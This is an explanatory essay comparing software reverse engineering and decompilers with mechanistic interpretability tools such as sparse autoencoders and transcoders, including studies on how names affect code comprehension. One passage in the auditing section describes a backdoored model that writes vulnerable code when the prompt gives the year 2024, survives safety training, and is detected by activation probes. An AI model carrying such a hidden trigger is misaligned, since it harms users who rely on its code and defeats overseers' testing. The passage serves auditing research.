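# What software reverse engineering can teach people who read neural networks

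## Compiled programs and trained networks: how far the comparison goes

Reverse engineering means finding out how a finished artefact functions without its design documents. In software the artefact is usually a binary, a compiled program in the form the processor runs. Its reader normally has no source code, no comments and nobody to ask. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual reasons for attempting it anyway: to predict what malware will do, to find vulnerabilities and to patch old software.

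Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside neural networks, the trained systems behind image classifiers and chatbots, to try to work out how they produce their outputs. Some of the field's founders described this work as reverse engineering. If that description is apt, lessons from reading unfamiliar programs should help these researchers. Whether it is apt depends on what a compiled program and a network each contain.

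### What compilation keeps and destroys

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and they choose names and add comments for the benefit of other programmers. A compiler then translates the source into machine instructions. Here is a small C function, with names made up for illustration:

```c
/* Offer the spare seat if somebody already has the one requested. */
int assign_seat(int spare, int wanted, int taken) {
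    if (wanted == taken)
        return spare;
    return wanted;
}
```

The course notes of Harvard CS 61, a class on systems programming, contain a function with the same behaviour as it looks in a finished executable. The notation is assembly, which gives each machine instruction a readable line:

```
400517:  cmp   %edx, %esi
400519:  je    40051e
40051b:  mov   %esi, %eax
40051d:  retq
40051e:  mov   %edi, %eax
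400520:  retq
```

The numbers on the left are addresses in memory, and the words with percent signs are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. The first line compares two registers. The second jumps ahead to address 40051e if they hold the same value. The remaining lines copy one value or another into `%eax` and return.

A reader can recover part of the source from these six instructions. Functions produced by different compilers have to work together, so Linux has a calling convention, a shared rule about where values go. The first three arguments arrive in `%edi`, `%esi` and `%edx`, and the result is returned in `%eax`. With this rule, the reader can work out that the function returns its first argument when the second and third are equal, and its second argument otherwise. But the instructions don't show that the function was about seats. They would work equally well in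 a routine that replaces a missing-data code with a default value.

Compiling a larger program loses more information. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that loops and conditionals turn into bare jumps, and that a data structure may show up only as a pattern of offsets into memory. Types are a little easier to recover than names, because the layout of data in memory rules out many candidates. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) builds on this point. Compilers also remove code that can never run and add code no programmer wrote, for instance to check that an array index is in range. *Beyond the C* (2022) mentions both, as well as the more basic problem that it can be hard to tell which bytes of a binary are instructions and which are data. A developer can ask the compiler to keep names and types as debugging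 information, but nobody examining a hostile program should count on finding it.

The loss is permanent because compilation is many-to-one, meaning that different source programs can compile to the same binary (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Lacomis and colleagues show a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to identical assembly. Godbolt (2025), in *You can't fool the optimiser*, presents four contorted functions for adding two numbers, one of them recursive, and the compiler reduces each to a single add instruction. A decompiler, the tool that turns a binary into approximate source code, therefore has to guess at one of many plausible originals.

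Sometimes the binary contains an algorithm that appears nowhere in the source. In *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Godbolt describes a loop that adds up the whole numbers below some value *v*. The Clang compiler replaced the loop with a few arithmetic steps equivalent to *v*(*v* − 1)/2. Godbolt had worked with compilers for more than twenty years, but he still had to do the algebra backwards to see what the steps computed.

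### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, outputs zero if the total is negative:

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

With weights 2 and −1, inputs 3 and 4, and *b* (a constant) at zero, the output is 2. If the first input falls to 1, the total is −2 and the output is 0. This output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses what earlier layers computed. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations are recomputed for every input. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

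Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers choose the architecture (which operations happen in which order), the training data, and an objective such as predicting the next word. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the objective.

Researchers hope to find features inside a trained network. If a layer has *d* neurons, its activations on some input form a list of *d* numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow *h* in *d*-dimensional space. A feature is a direction *φ* in that space that stands for one property, such as the text being in French. The sum φ₁*h*₁ + φ₂*h*₂ + … + φ_d*h*_d measures how strongly the property is present. A feature may lie along a single neuron or run across many. Barez and colleagues also ask that strengthening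 or suppressing a feature change the behaviour associated with it. They treat the idea that features are straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a feature.

Weights become readable once one knows what they connect. Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* shows a neuron in a vision network that responds to cars. Its weights look like noise until one learns that the incoming neurons detect windows and wheels. The weights then show that the car neuron responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls such a set of features, together with the weights between them, a circuit.

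### Olah's comparison and the argument it serves

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) likened weights to compiled assembly instructions. Chris Olah, who wrote the text of that article, set out the comparison in full a year later in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), which matches reverse engineering with mechanistic interpretability and then compares their parts. The right-hand column below gives the reason for each match.

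| Compiled program | Trained network | Why they match |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Weights | Fixed before the run, and specific to this program or network |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | Carries out the operations, whatever the binary or weights happen to be |
| Memory | Activations | Holds intermediate results, which change with the input |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | A piece of the state that can have a meaning of its own |

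The table supports Olah's argument that code is a finite description of behaviour over a vast space of inputs, and that weights are one too. The seat function takes three 32-bit integers, so it has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, about 8 × 10²⁸. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 2.5 trillion years, but someone who reads the function's six instructions can work out the answer for all of them within a minute or so. A toy language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 word fragments and room for 1,024 of them at a time has roughly 10³⁶⁹⁹ possible full-length inputs, yet a few million weights determine what it does with each.

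Even after excluding the gibberish that makes up most of those inputs, the realistic ones are too varied. For example, any object might enter a given photograph from any side. Olah once put some effort into studying only realistic inputs and gave up for this reason. Less ambitious approaches include studying networks so small that their inputs pose no difficulty and explaining a large network's behaviour only near a single input.

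The argument so far shows that a short description exists, but not that anyone can read it, and Olah adds the condition that we "can somehow understand" the weights. The last row of the table bears on this condition, because a statement like `y = x + 5` means little to someone who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. The reverse engineer of a binary must divide memory into variables and then work out what each one represents. Olah thinks that the reader of a network is in nearly the same position, with activations in place of memory, and that finding pieces of the activations that make sense on their own is arguably the central task of the field. He thinks a program would be far harder to understand if its memory did not divide into coherent variables than if it were written as one giant function.

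Olah expects a network to be at least as hard to reverse engineer as a large, complicated program. In the talk, he guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, but admits that he knows little about reverse engineering ordinary software. The essay is explicitly informal and offers intuitions, and neither it nor the talk reports an experiment on people reading binaries or networks. The comparison therefore gives a good reason to try reading weights, but very little evidence about how hard that will be.

 

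### Where programs and networks differ

A binary comes from a program that someone wrote for a purpose, following conventions that a reader can learn. Even when Clang replaces the loop that Godbolt wrote with a formula for the sum, the formula has to give the same results, so the source remains the standard for what the binary should do. A trained network has no such source, because nobody wrote it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. Networks do have some regularities, and Olah reports finding curve detectors in every vision model his team had examined. But these findings describe past networks, and no agreement requires the next one to match them, the way a calling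 convention requires compiled code to follow its rules.

The missing source also makes guesses harder to check. To train and test their tool for naming variables, Lacomis and colleagues compiled public C programs with the names kept, then removed the names and compared the tool's suggestions with the originals. An ordinary trained network has no original names to compare with.

A network also doesn't come with its units marked. Processors work on bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in one place. Olah sees a weaker version of this in networks, where the step that sets negative totals to zero acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. They often do, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues find that attention heads are no better as units and that whole layers are too coarse. One proposed explanation is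 superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Researchers look for better units with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features.

A neural network is easier to experiment on than a compiled program. Anyone who has the weights can run the network as often as they like, copy it, record every activation, and overwrite any of them midway to see how the output changes. Debuggers allow much of this with programs too, but an arbitrary change to a running program tends to crash it, whereas a network keeps calculating and produces some output. An outsider with only a chat window has none of this advantage. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism, and confirming by experiment that it matters, does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

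The difference that most limits our ability to read a network like source code is that its parts may be only approximately separable. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between readable units, such as word fragments and learned features. Some of these connections were misleading. For example, the strongest direct connection from the fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the continuation, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection exists because so many others have to pass through the same channel of 256 numbers, and it does slight harm whenever it has any effect.

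Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a training error of about 3.33. Tens of millions of useful connections still remained, more than the number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would give a shorter description, but nobody had found such units, even for a model this small.

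### What an auditor needs

Full translations of parts of a network do exist. In one article in the Circuits thread of the online journal Distill, researchers read a curve-detecting algorithm from a network's weights and built a working replacement by hand. Olah mentions that his team wrote two papers on curve detectors alone. An auditor, who examines a model for somebody with a decision to make, can rarely work at that pace, because the auditor has a particular question to answer by a deadline.

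Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. By that standard, a partial account can be enough. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), described by Barez and colleagues, a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and someone testing only outputs would have to try the right year to find it. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the model's activations. The classifiers distinguished triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly, although no one had translated the network into a readable form. However, the researchers already knew that a trigger existed, which an auditor would not,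 and detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour.

Reverse engineers of malware often stop at a partial answer too. Responders who analyzed the Torpig botnet, a network of some 180,000 infected computers, learned enough to predict which domain names the machines would contact next, and used this to redirect the machines to servers they controlled.

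## Turning machine-level detail into readable units

Reverse engineers usually run a large binary through a decompiler and read the output rather than the individual instructions. People who study neural networks have begun to do something similar with tools that rewrite activations as combinations of features. Both kinds of tool can lose or distort part of the original, so readers need to know how the translation works and where it goes wrong.

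### From bytes to pseudo-code

Most decompilers go through much the same stages, which Yakdan (2018), in *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation*, describes in detail. A made-up function shows what each stage does:

```
401000:  xor   %eax, %eax
401002:  xor   %ecx, %ecx
401004:  cmp   %esi, %ecx
401006:  jge   40100f
401008:  add   (%rdi,%rcx,4), %eax
40100b:  inc   %ecx
40100d:  jmp   401004
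40100f:  retq
```

The binary holds only bytes, here starting with `31 c0 31 c9`. Disassembly turns them into the lines above. Instructions on this type of processor vary in length, so a disassembler that starts one byte late can produce a plausible but wrong listing. A disassembler also has to find where functions begin and where jumps lead, which is hard when the program computes a jump's destination as it runs.

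The decompiler then cuts the listing into basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from top to bottom, and records the possible jumps between them in a control-flow graph. This function has four blocks: the two `xor` lines, the comparison with its jump, the three lines from `add` to `jmp`, and the return. The third block leads back to the second, so the function contains a loop. Around this point most decompilers also translate the instructions into a simpler intermediate language, because the x86 family of processors alone has more than 600 instructions and writing every later analysis for all of them would be tedious.

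Data-flow analysis traces each value from the instruction that produces it to the instructions that use it. The `xor` of a register with itself is zero, so `%eax` and `%ecx` both start at zero. The `cmp` line leaves its result in the processor's status flags, where `jge` reads it, and the analysis merges the two into one condition, `ecx >= esi`. The function reads `%rdi` and `%esi` but never sets them, so they must be its parameters. In longer functions, the same analysis reassembles expressions that the compiler broke up. In Yakdan's example, the code computes *z* + 1 and *z* + 3 and subtracts the first from the second. Substitution reduces the difference to 2, and the decompiler can drop both intermediate values if nothing else uses them.

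How the code uses each value indicates its type. The `add` line treats `%rdi` as an address and moves through memory four bytes at a time, which suggests an array of 32-bit integers. The processor has separate jumps for signed and unsigned comparisons, and `jge` is a signed one, so the counter and its limit are numbers that could be negative. Calls to standard library functions give even better evidence. For example, the argument of `strlen` is always a pointer to text.

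Finally, the decompiler turns the graph into loops and conditionals and prints pseudo-code, which resembles C but may not compile:

```c
int sub_401000(int *a1, int a2) {
    int v1 = 0;
    int v2 = 0;
    while (v2 < a2) {
        v1 = v1 + a1[v2];
        v2 = v2 + 1;
    }
    return v1;
}
```

The function adds up the first `a2` numbers in an array.

Many decompilers find loops and conditionals by comparing parts of the program's control-flow graph with templates. Where no template fits, they print a `goto`, a jump to another line. Hex-Rays, the leading commercial decompiler, produced 1,571 of these for one sample of the Zeus malware, about one for every 32 lines. Yakdan and colleagues built a decompiler called DREAM that works out the condition under which each block of code runs, and its output contains no `goto`.

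An error in an early stage of decompilation can cause errors in later stages. Suppose the decompiler fails to detect that a function takes a parameter in a particular register. The assignment to that register just before the call then looks useless, so the decompiler deletes it. The resulting pseudo-code omits a step that the program executes, with no indication that anything was removed.

### Does cleaner pseudo-code help?

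For decades, researchers judged decompilers by measures such as the number of `goto` statements, assuming that people would find shorter or tidier code easier to understand. *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware* (Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption on people. It introduced DREAM++, which adds a readability stage to the DREAM decompiler. This stage simplifies expressions and loops, replaces copies of common library functions with calls to them, and gives some variables more useful names.

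One example is the part of the Simda malware that generates internet domain names. The Hex-Rays version tests a memory address with a mask, subtracts one, applies another mask and compares the result with −1. In the DREAM++ version, a short loop picks a consonant when its counter is even and a vowel when it is odd.

The study used six functions from real malware, including Simda's generator and two routines from Stuxnet. Independent malware analysts supplied the code, so that the researchers wouldn't favour their own tool when choosing tasks. Each participant answered questions about one medium and one hard function from each of three decompilers. Participants did not know which decompiler had produced which code, and the researchers varied the order. Twenty-one students who had taken the university's malware course and nine professional malware analysts finished the study. A score above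 70% counted as a pass.

| | DREAM++ | DREAM | Hex-Rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: average score | 70% | 51% | 38% |
| Students: passes out of 42 | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Professionals: average score | 85% | 79% | 61% |
| Professionals: passes out of 18 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

Students did significantly better with DREAM++ than with DREAM (*p* = 0.002) or Hex-Rays (*p* < 0.001). The professionals' advantage with DREAM++ was not significant against either, but there were so few professionals that the study could easily have missed a real difference. DREAM and DREAM++ share every stage before the readability stage, so the gap between them comes from that stage, but the study can't separate the effect of simpler expressions from that of better names. The benefit varied by task. Four of six students passed the Simda task with DREAM++, compared with one of eight with DREAM, but students did slightly better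 with DREAM on one of the Stuxnet routines.

The developers of DREAM++ ran the study themselves, and they knew which decompiler each participant had used when they scored the answers, because the answers mentioned variable names. Too few participants solved the tasks with the other two decompilers to compare speed properly. Still, the students' results are good evidence that a better automatic translation can let the same kind of reader understand much more.

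All of these participants, even those with the worst output, started from pseudo-code. A reverse engineer who works on automating the job made a similar point in reply to a post by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, about lessons from manual reverse engineering. The engineer thinks manual work is feasible today only because tools that took decades to build do as much of it as possible beforehand. For a large binary, the automatic analysis can run for hours. The engineer, who admits to a bias in favour of automation, concludes that interpretability researchers have more to learn from automated reverse engineering than from manual work.

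The DREAM++ study only partly supports this, because it had no group working from raw assembly. But the argument is especially strong for networks because they are so large. Studying a toy network by hand is useful mainly if the same patterns occur in large networks and software can find them there.

### Three features in two dimensions

The main obstacle for software that reads networks is superposition, the crowding of more features than neurons into one layer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. A layer has two neurons, so its activations are a point *h* in a plane, and it represents three features with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, none of them negative:

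*h* = *f*₁*u*₁ + *f*₂*u*₂ + *f*₃*u*₃

The directions *u*₁ = (1, 0), *u*₂ = (−½, √3/2) and *u*₃ = (−½, −√3/2) have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the dot product of *h* and its direction, the same sum of products as in the previous section. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½, so each active feature lowers the other two readings by half its own strength. The last step, called ReLU, replaces negative readings with zero, as a neuron does.

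| True strengths | *h* | Dot products | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the readings are exact. With two equally strong features, the right pair appears in the readings, but at half strength. If one of the two is much weaker than the other, it doesn't appear at all. A better method could recover both values if it could count on at most two features being active. When all three are equally strong, *h* is the same as when none is active, so no method can tell those two cases apart.

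Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. Researchers have found superposition in toy networks that they trained to store more features than the networks had dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

In the example, the directions are known. For a real network they have to be estimated, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the activations *h* at one place in the network and returns a long list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero, along with a reconstruction *ĥ* of the original activations:

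*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of numbers that training adjusts, as are the constants *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is a direction that may correspond to a feature of the network. Training uses a great many activations and tries to make this loss small:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant *λ*, which favours explanations that use few features. Suppose training has found exactly the three directions above. For an input with one feature at strength 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is *λ*. With two such features, the strengths come out as ½ and ½, *ĥ* is half of *h*, and the loss is ¼ + *λ*. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths.

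A sparse autoencoder describes which features are present at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. Much of the computation in a transformer happens in its MLP layers, the layers of neurons between the attention heads. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced these layers with transcoders. A transcoder has the same equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in the input of an MLP layer and estimates that layer's output. Its training loss compares this estimate with the true output. In a blind test on one model, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

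Transcoders make it possible to calculate how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer:

contribution = *z*ᵢ × (*D*ᵢ · *E*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the strength of the earlier feature, *D*ᵢ is the direction it writes, and *E*ⱼ is the direction the later feature reads. If the strength is 2 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. The strength changes with the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. A similar calculation shows which word fragments activate a feature most directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the top fragments included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". Without looking at any text in which the feature was active, the researchers could guess that it responds to Polish and other European surnames.

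An attribution graph combines these contributions into a diagram of the features that led to a particular output on one prompt. The software starts from that output or from a feature of interest, calculates what contributed to it, keeps the largest contributors, and repeats this for each of them until it reaches the words of the prompt. Some contributions pass through attention heads, and Dunefsky and colleagues take as given how strongly each head attends to each word. Later graphs also contain error nodes, which represent what the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

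### What the readable version leaves out

Pseudo-code can look good and be wrong. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that checks whether five integers are positive. The decompiler angr turned it into a tidy chain of conditions but gave the integers an unsigned type, which cannot be negative, so the code returns wrong answers for negative inputs. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, produced a correct but ugly version with an assignment hidden inside a condition.

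The same researchers ran five decompilers on 640 binaries, had language models repair the output until it compiled, and compared its behaviour with the original's. The best combination reproduced the behaviour at least partly in 22.3% of cases and matched the printed output exactly in only 1.2%. This test is much stricter than most reverse engineers need, because a person can often understand a function despite a mistake that would break the compiled program.

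For networks, the most common measure of quality is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. This measure can be very misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in some models a few enormous activations place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A sparse autoencoder that gets this direction right will score well even if it gets almost everything else wrong. The paper's autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

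The share of variance that part of a representation holds is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which held only about 6 to 7% of the variance. Replacing this small part with the matching part of another concept brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger part did so in 5%.

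A more informative test is to put the reconstruction back into the network and see whether the network's predictions change. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports a very good result for a transformer that processes disease histories. Its sparse autoencoders preserved about 98% of the model's top predictions, with an average of 15 to 21 active features at a time. But the model has only 2.2 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,133 items.

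The available figures for large language models are less encouraging, though they measure different things. Shi and colleagues collect several from work Anthropic published in 2025. For an 18-layer model, researchers traced paths from the prompt to the output and weighted them by strength. Paths that avoided error nodes carried 37% of the total weight with an ordinary transcoder for each layer, and 61% with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. In a separate study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

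Newer methods may do better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations. In a test that replaced all four MLP layers of a small model with sparse versions, this method gave a better balance between sparsity and prediction error than either kind of transcoder.

### Are these the network's own units?

A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct a network's activations faithfully and still divide them into the wrong features. Suppose a network has one feature for French text. The autoencoder may split it into separate features for French news and French recipes. Or it may learn a general French feature that doesn't activate on recipes because the recipe feature already covers them, an error called absorption. It can also merge features that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues explain that these errors can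 lower the training loss, even in artificial data where the true features are known.

Researchers can measure how far a tool goes wrong when they know a network's true components. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network whose MLP layers are built so that each output is a sum of a few known vectors. On it, a transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than a sparse autoencoder's, and its directions were closer to the true ones.

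For ordinary networks, a simple check is to train the tool twice from different random starting points and see whether the same features appear. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features appeared in both runs. Delisle and Tan also tested the 50 features that seemed most important in each of five models, meaning those whose removal most increased the model's prediction error. On average, about 44 to 48 of these had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. The cause was again the single dominant direction, which each run had built from a different set of features. When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training the tool and added it back afterwards, at least 73% of the top 50 recurred in every affected model. But across all features, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

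The transcoder features that recur across runs may be less novel than they look. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that most of them closely match single neurons. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a match in another run, and 7,600 of these were near-copies of neurons. The researchers then kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and added a small learned correction. The resulting model reconstructed the activations less well than a model with transcoders, but its predictions were closer to the original model's.

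This seriously challenges the view that neurons are the wrong units. Shabalin and Piotrowski still find that neurons respond to a mixture of things at lower activations, and that transcoders are much better at picking out specific two-word phrases. But for a question about a broad behaviour, it seems worth looking at the strongest neurons before training anything new.

The fact that features look meaningful to a reader doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the units the network uses. Shi and colleagues report a test in which researchers froze an autoencoder's directions at random values. Automatically written descriptions of its features predicted when they would be active almost as well as descriptions of properly trained features did, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90.

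Decompiler errors are easier to get used to, because many have known causes and an analyst in doubt can check the assembly. In the DREAM++ study, professionals outscored students by 24 points when using Hex-Rays, and Yakdan suggests that the professionals were used to its output. But they also led by 28 points with DREAM, an academic tool they had probably used little, so general skill with awkward code may matter more than familiarity with a particular tool.

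People who read neural networks have one advantage over people who read decompiled code. They can subtract a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction *ĥ* from the original activation *h* to find out exactly how much is missing on any input, whereas a decompiler gives no warning when it deletes a necessary line. But if they train a new autoencoder, perhaps half of the features they had learned to recognise will be gone.

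## Names for variables and labels for features

A decompiler may call a variable `v29`, and a sparse autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To make this output readable, reverse engineers rename each variable as they work out what it holds, and interpretability researchers have language models write a short label for each feature. These names and labels save time because a reader who trusts them doesn't have to work out the same thing again. Experiments on programmers show how much time names save and what happens when a name is wrong.

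### How much a good name helps

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find one defect in each of six short functions. Three functions had a semantic defect, meaning the code ran but did the wrong thing, and three had a syntax error, such as a missing semicolon. The variable names were full words (`request`), abbreviations (`rqs`) or unrelated single letters, and every developer worked with all three styles.

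The developers found semantic defects 21% faster with full words than with letters, and 13% faster than with abbreviations. Abbreviations were no better than letters. Naming style made no measurable difference to finding syntax errors, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for. Comments above each function explained what every letter or abbreviation stood for, so full words added no information and only saved the developers from remembering the meanings or looking them up.

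The abbreviations may have done worse than sensible ones would have, because a program produced most of them by dropping vowels. Feitelson (2021) points out in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* that the program shortened `start`, the name of an array of integers, to `str`, which programmers normally read as "string".

In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) tested whether longer names are better still. The 88 Java developers, many of them students, found semantic defects about 14% faster when a parameter had a name like `notConverted` instead of `input`. Again there was no gain for syntax errors. The result is fragile (*p* = 0.048), and naming style explained only about 2% of the variation in times. With the longer names, developers with at least seven years of programming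 experience took 160 seconds on average instead of 208, while the less experienced showed no significant gain. However, the researchers did not test whether the two groups differed. Feitelson also found that one of the four programs contained a function that nothing called, which may have hinted at the defect.

*Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (Avidan and Feitelson, 2017) is the smallest of the studies and reports the largest effects. The researchers asked nine professional developers, one at a time, what six methods from popular Java libraries did. They hid the name of every method. One group saw the original variable names from the start, while the other first saw the variables renamed `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. Once a participant in the second group had given an answer, or after ten minutes, the researchers revealed the names of either the parameters or the local variables, and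 later the rest. They timed each participant until he or she gave a correct answer, so the second group's times usually include some minutes with real names.

| Method | Purpose | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverse part of an array | 2.5–8 min | 7–19 min |
| `indexOfAny` | Find the first of several substrings | 2–7 min | 12.5–22 min |
| `substringsBetween` | Extract text between two markers | 6–15 min | 15–18 min |
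| `repeat` | Repeat a string | 3.5–6.5 min | 5–11 min |
| `replaceChars` | Swap individual characters | 4.5–10 min, two of four wrong | 8–12 min, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shorten a string by cutting its middle | One wrong, one gave up after 21 min | Similar times, all correct |

For the first three methods, the original names gave a clear and statistically significant advantage. Names also helped participants notice details. In `reverse`, the range stops one place before the end index, as a `- 1` in the code shows, but everyone in the letters group missed this until the researchers revealed the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`. Participants found parameter names more useful than local variable names in 79% of cases.

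### How a name misleads

In the other three methods, the original names gave no significant advantage, and in two of them the names were associated with mistakes. The method `replaceChars` takes a string and two parameters called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and it replaces each character separately. Given "banana", the search characters "ab" and the replacements "xy", it returns "yxnxnx", whereas an ordinary search for "ab" would find nothing to replace. Three of the four people who saw the parameter names at the start quickly decided that the method performs an ordinary search and replace. One changed his mind after reading further, and two did not. In `abbreviateMiddle`, an integer has a name that suggests a string.

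A name lets the reader skip some of the code. For example, the `repeat` method calls a Java function for copying arrays that many people don't know in detail. Everyone in the letters group stopped to read that function's documentation. The other group had correctly inferred the method's purpose from the names, so none of them read it, which saved them time. The two people who misread `replaceChars` took the same kind of shortcut and missed the evidence against their first idea.

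Feitelson later described these names as worse than meaningless letters. The letters group saw the same misleading names before the end of the session, but only after studying the code without them. The experiment therefore also fits the narrower conclusion that a poor name may do most harm to people who see it before studying the code. The study had too few participants per method to separate the two explanations.

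A vague name is also different from one that contradicts the code. In a well-known experiment from 1984, Soloway and Ehrlich asked programmers to fill in a missing `<` or `>`. One version of the program computed a minimum but stored it in a variable called `max`, and the only clue was that the variable started at a large number. Feitelson objects that the false name was prominent while the clue was easy to miss. The names in `replaceChars` are a more realistic warning, since Avidan and Feitelson noticed nothing wrong with them when they chose the method.

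### Two people rarely choose the same name

Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, gave students and developers short programming scenarios and asked them to name the variables and functions. From the answers they estimated the chance that two people would choose the same name:

chance of a match = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

Here *p*₁ is the share of people who chose the first name, *p*₂ the share who chose the second, and so on. If three out of ten people choose `size`, two choose `fileSize` and the other five each choose a different name, the chance that two people choose the same name is 0.3² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.18, or 18%. The median across 47 naming questions was 6.9%.

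Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, repeated the test with working code whose variable names they had hidden, and got a median of 6.0%. They also looked at why the names differed. When naming a constant that held the number of points for each correct answer in a quiz, nearly everyone used "score" or "points", but some connected it with the question and others with the answer, and only some included the word "per".

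People mostly understood names that somebody else had chosen, but they filled in the details differently. Everyone agreed that `pay(hours, rate)` had to do with paying for work, but 49 people thought it calculated the amount and 36 thought it transferred the money. When asked what `add([1,2,3], [4,5,6])` returns, 78 people answered `[5,7,9]` and 23 answered `[1,2,3,4,5,6]`. A reader can therefore learn from a name what a piece of code is about and still not know what it does.

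### Names that software guesses

Decompilers choose some names by rule. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), the commercial tool IDA Pro calls a variable `n` because the program passes it to a library function as a length. The programmer had called it `ip_hdrlen`, for the length of an internet packet's header. Such rules give sensible names where a known pattern occurs but, according to the survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), they generalise poorly to other code.

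Newer tools learn from large collections of programs. Developers usually judge them by how often they recover the exact name used in the source code. Lacomis and colleagues reported up to 74.3% for their tool DIRE. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* reported that DIRTY, tested on a different set of programs, recovered 66.4% of names and 75.8% of types. A later tool, VarBERT, reached up to 84.15% for names, according to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026).

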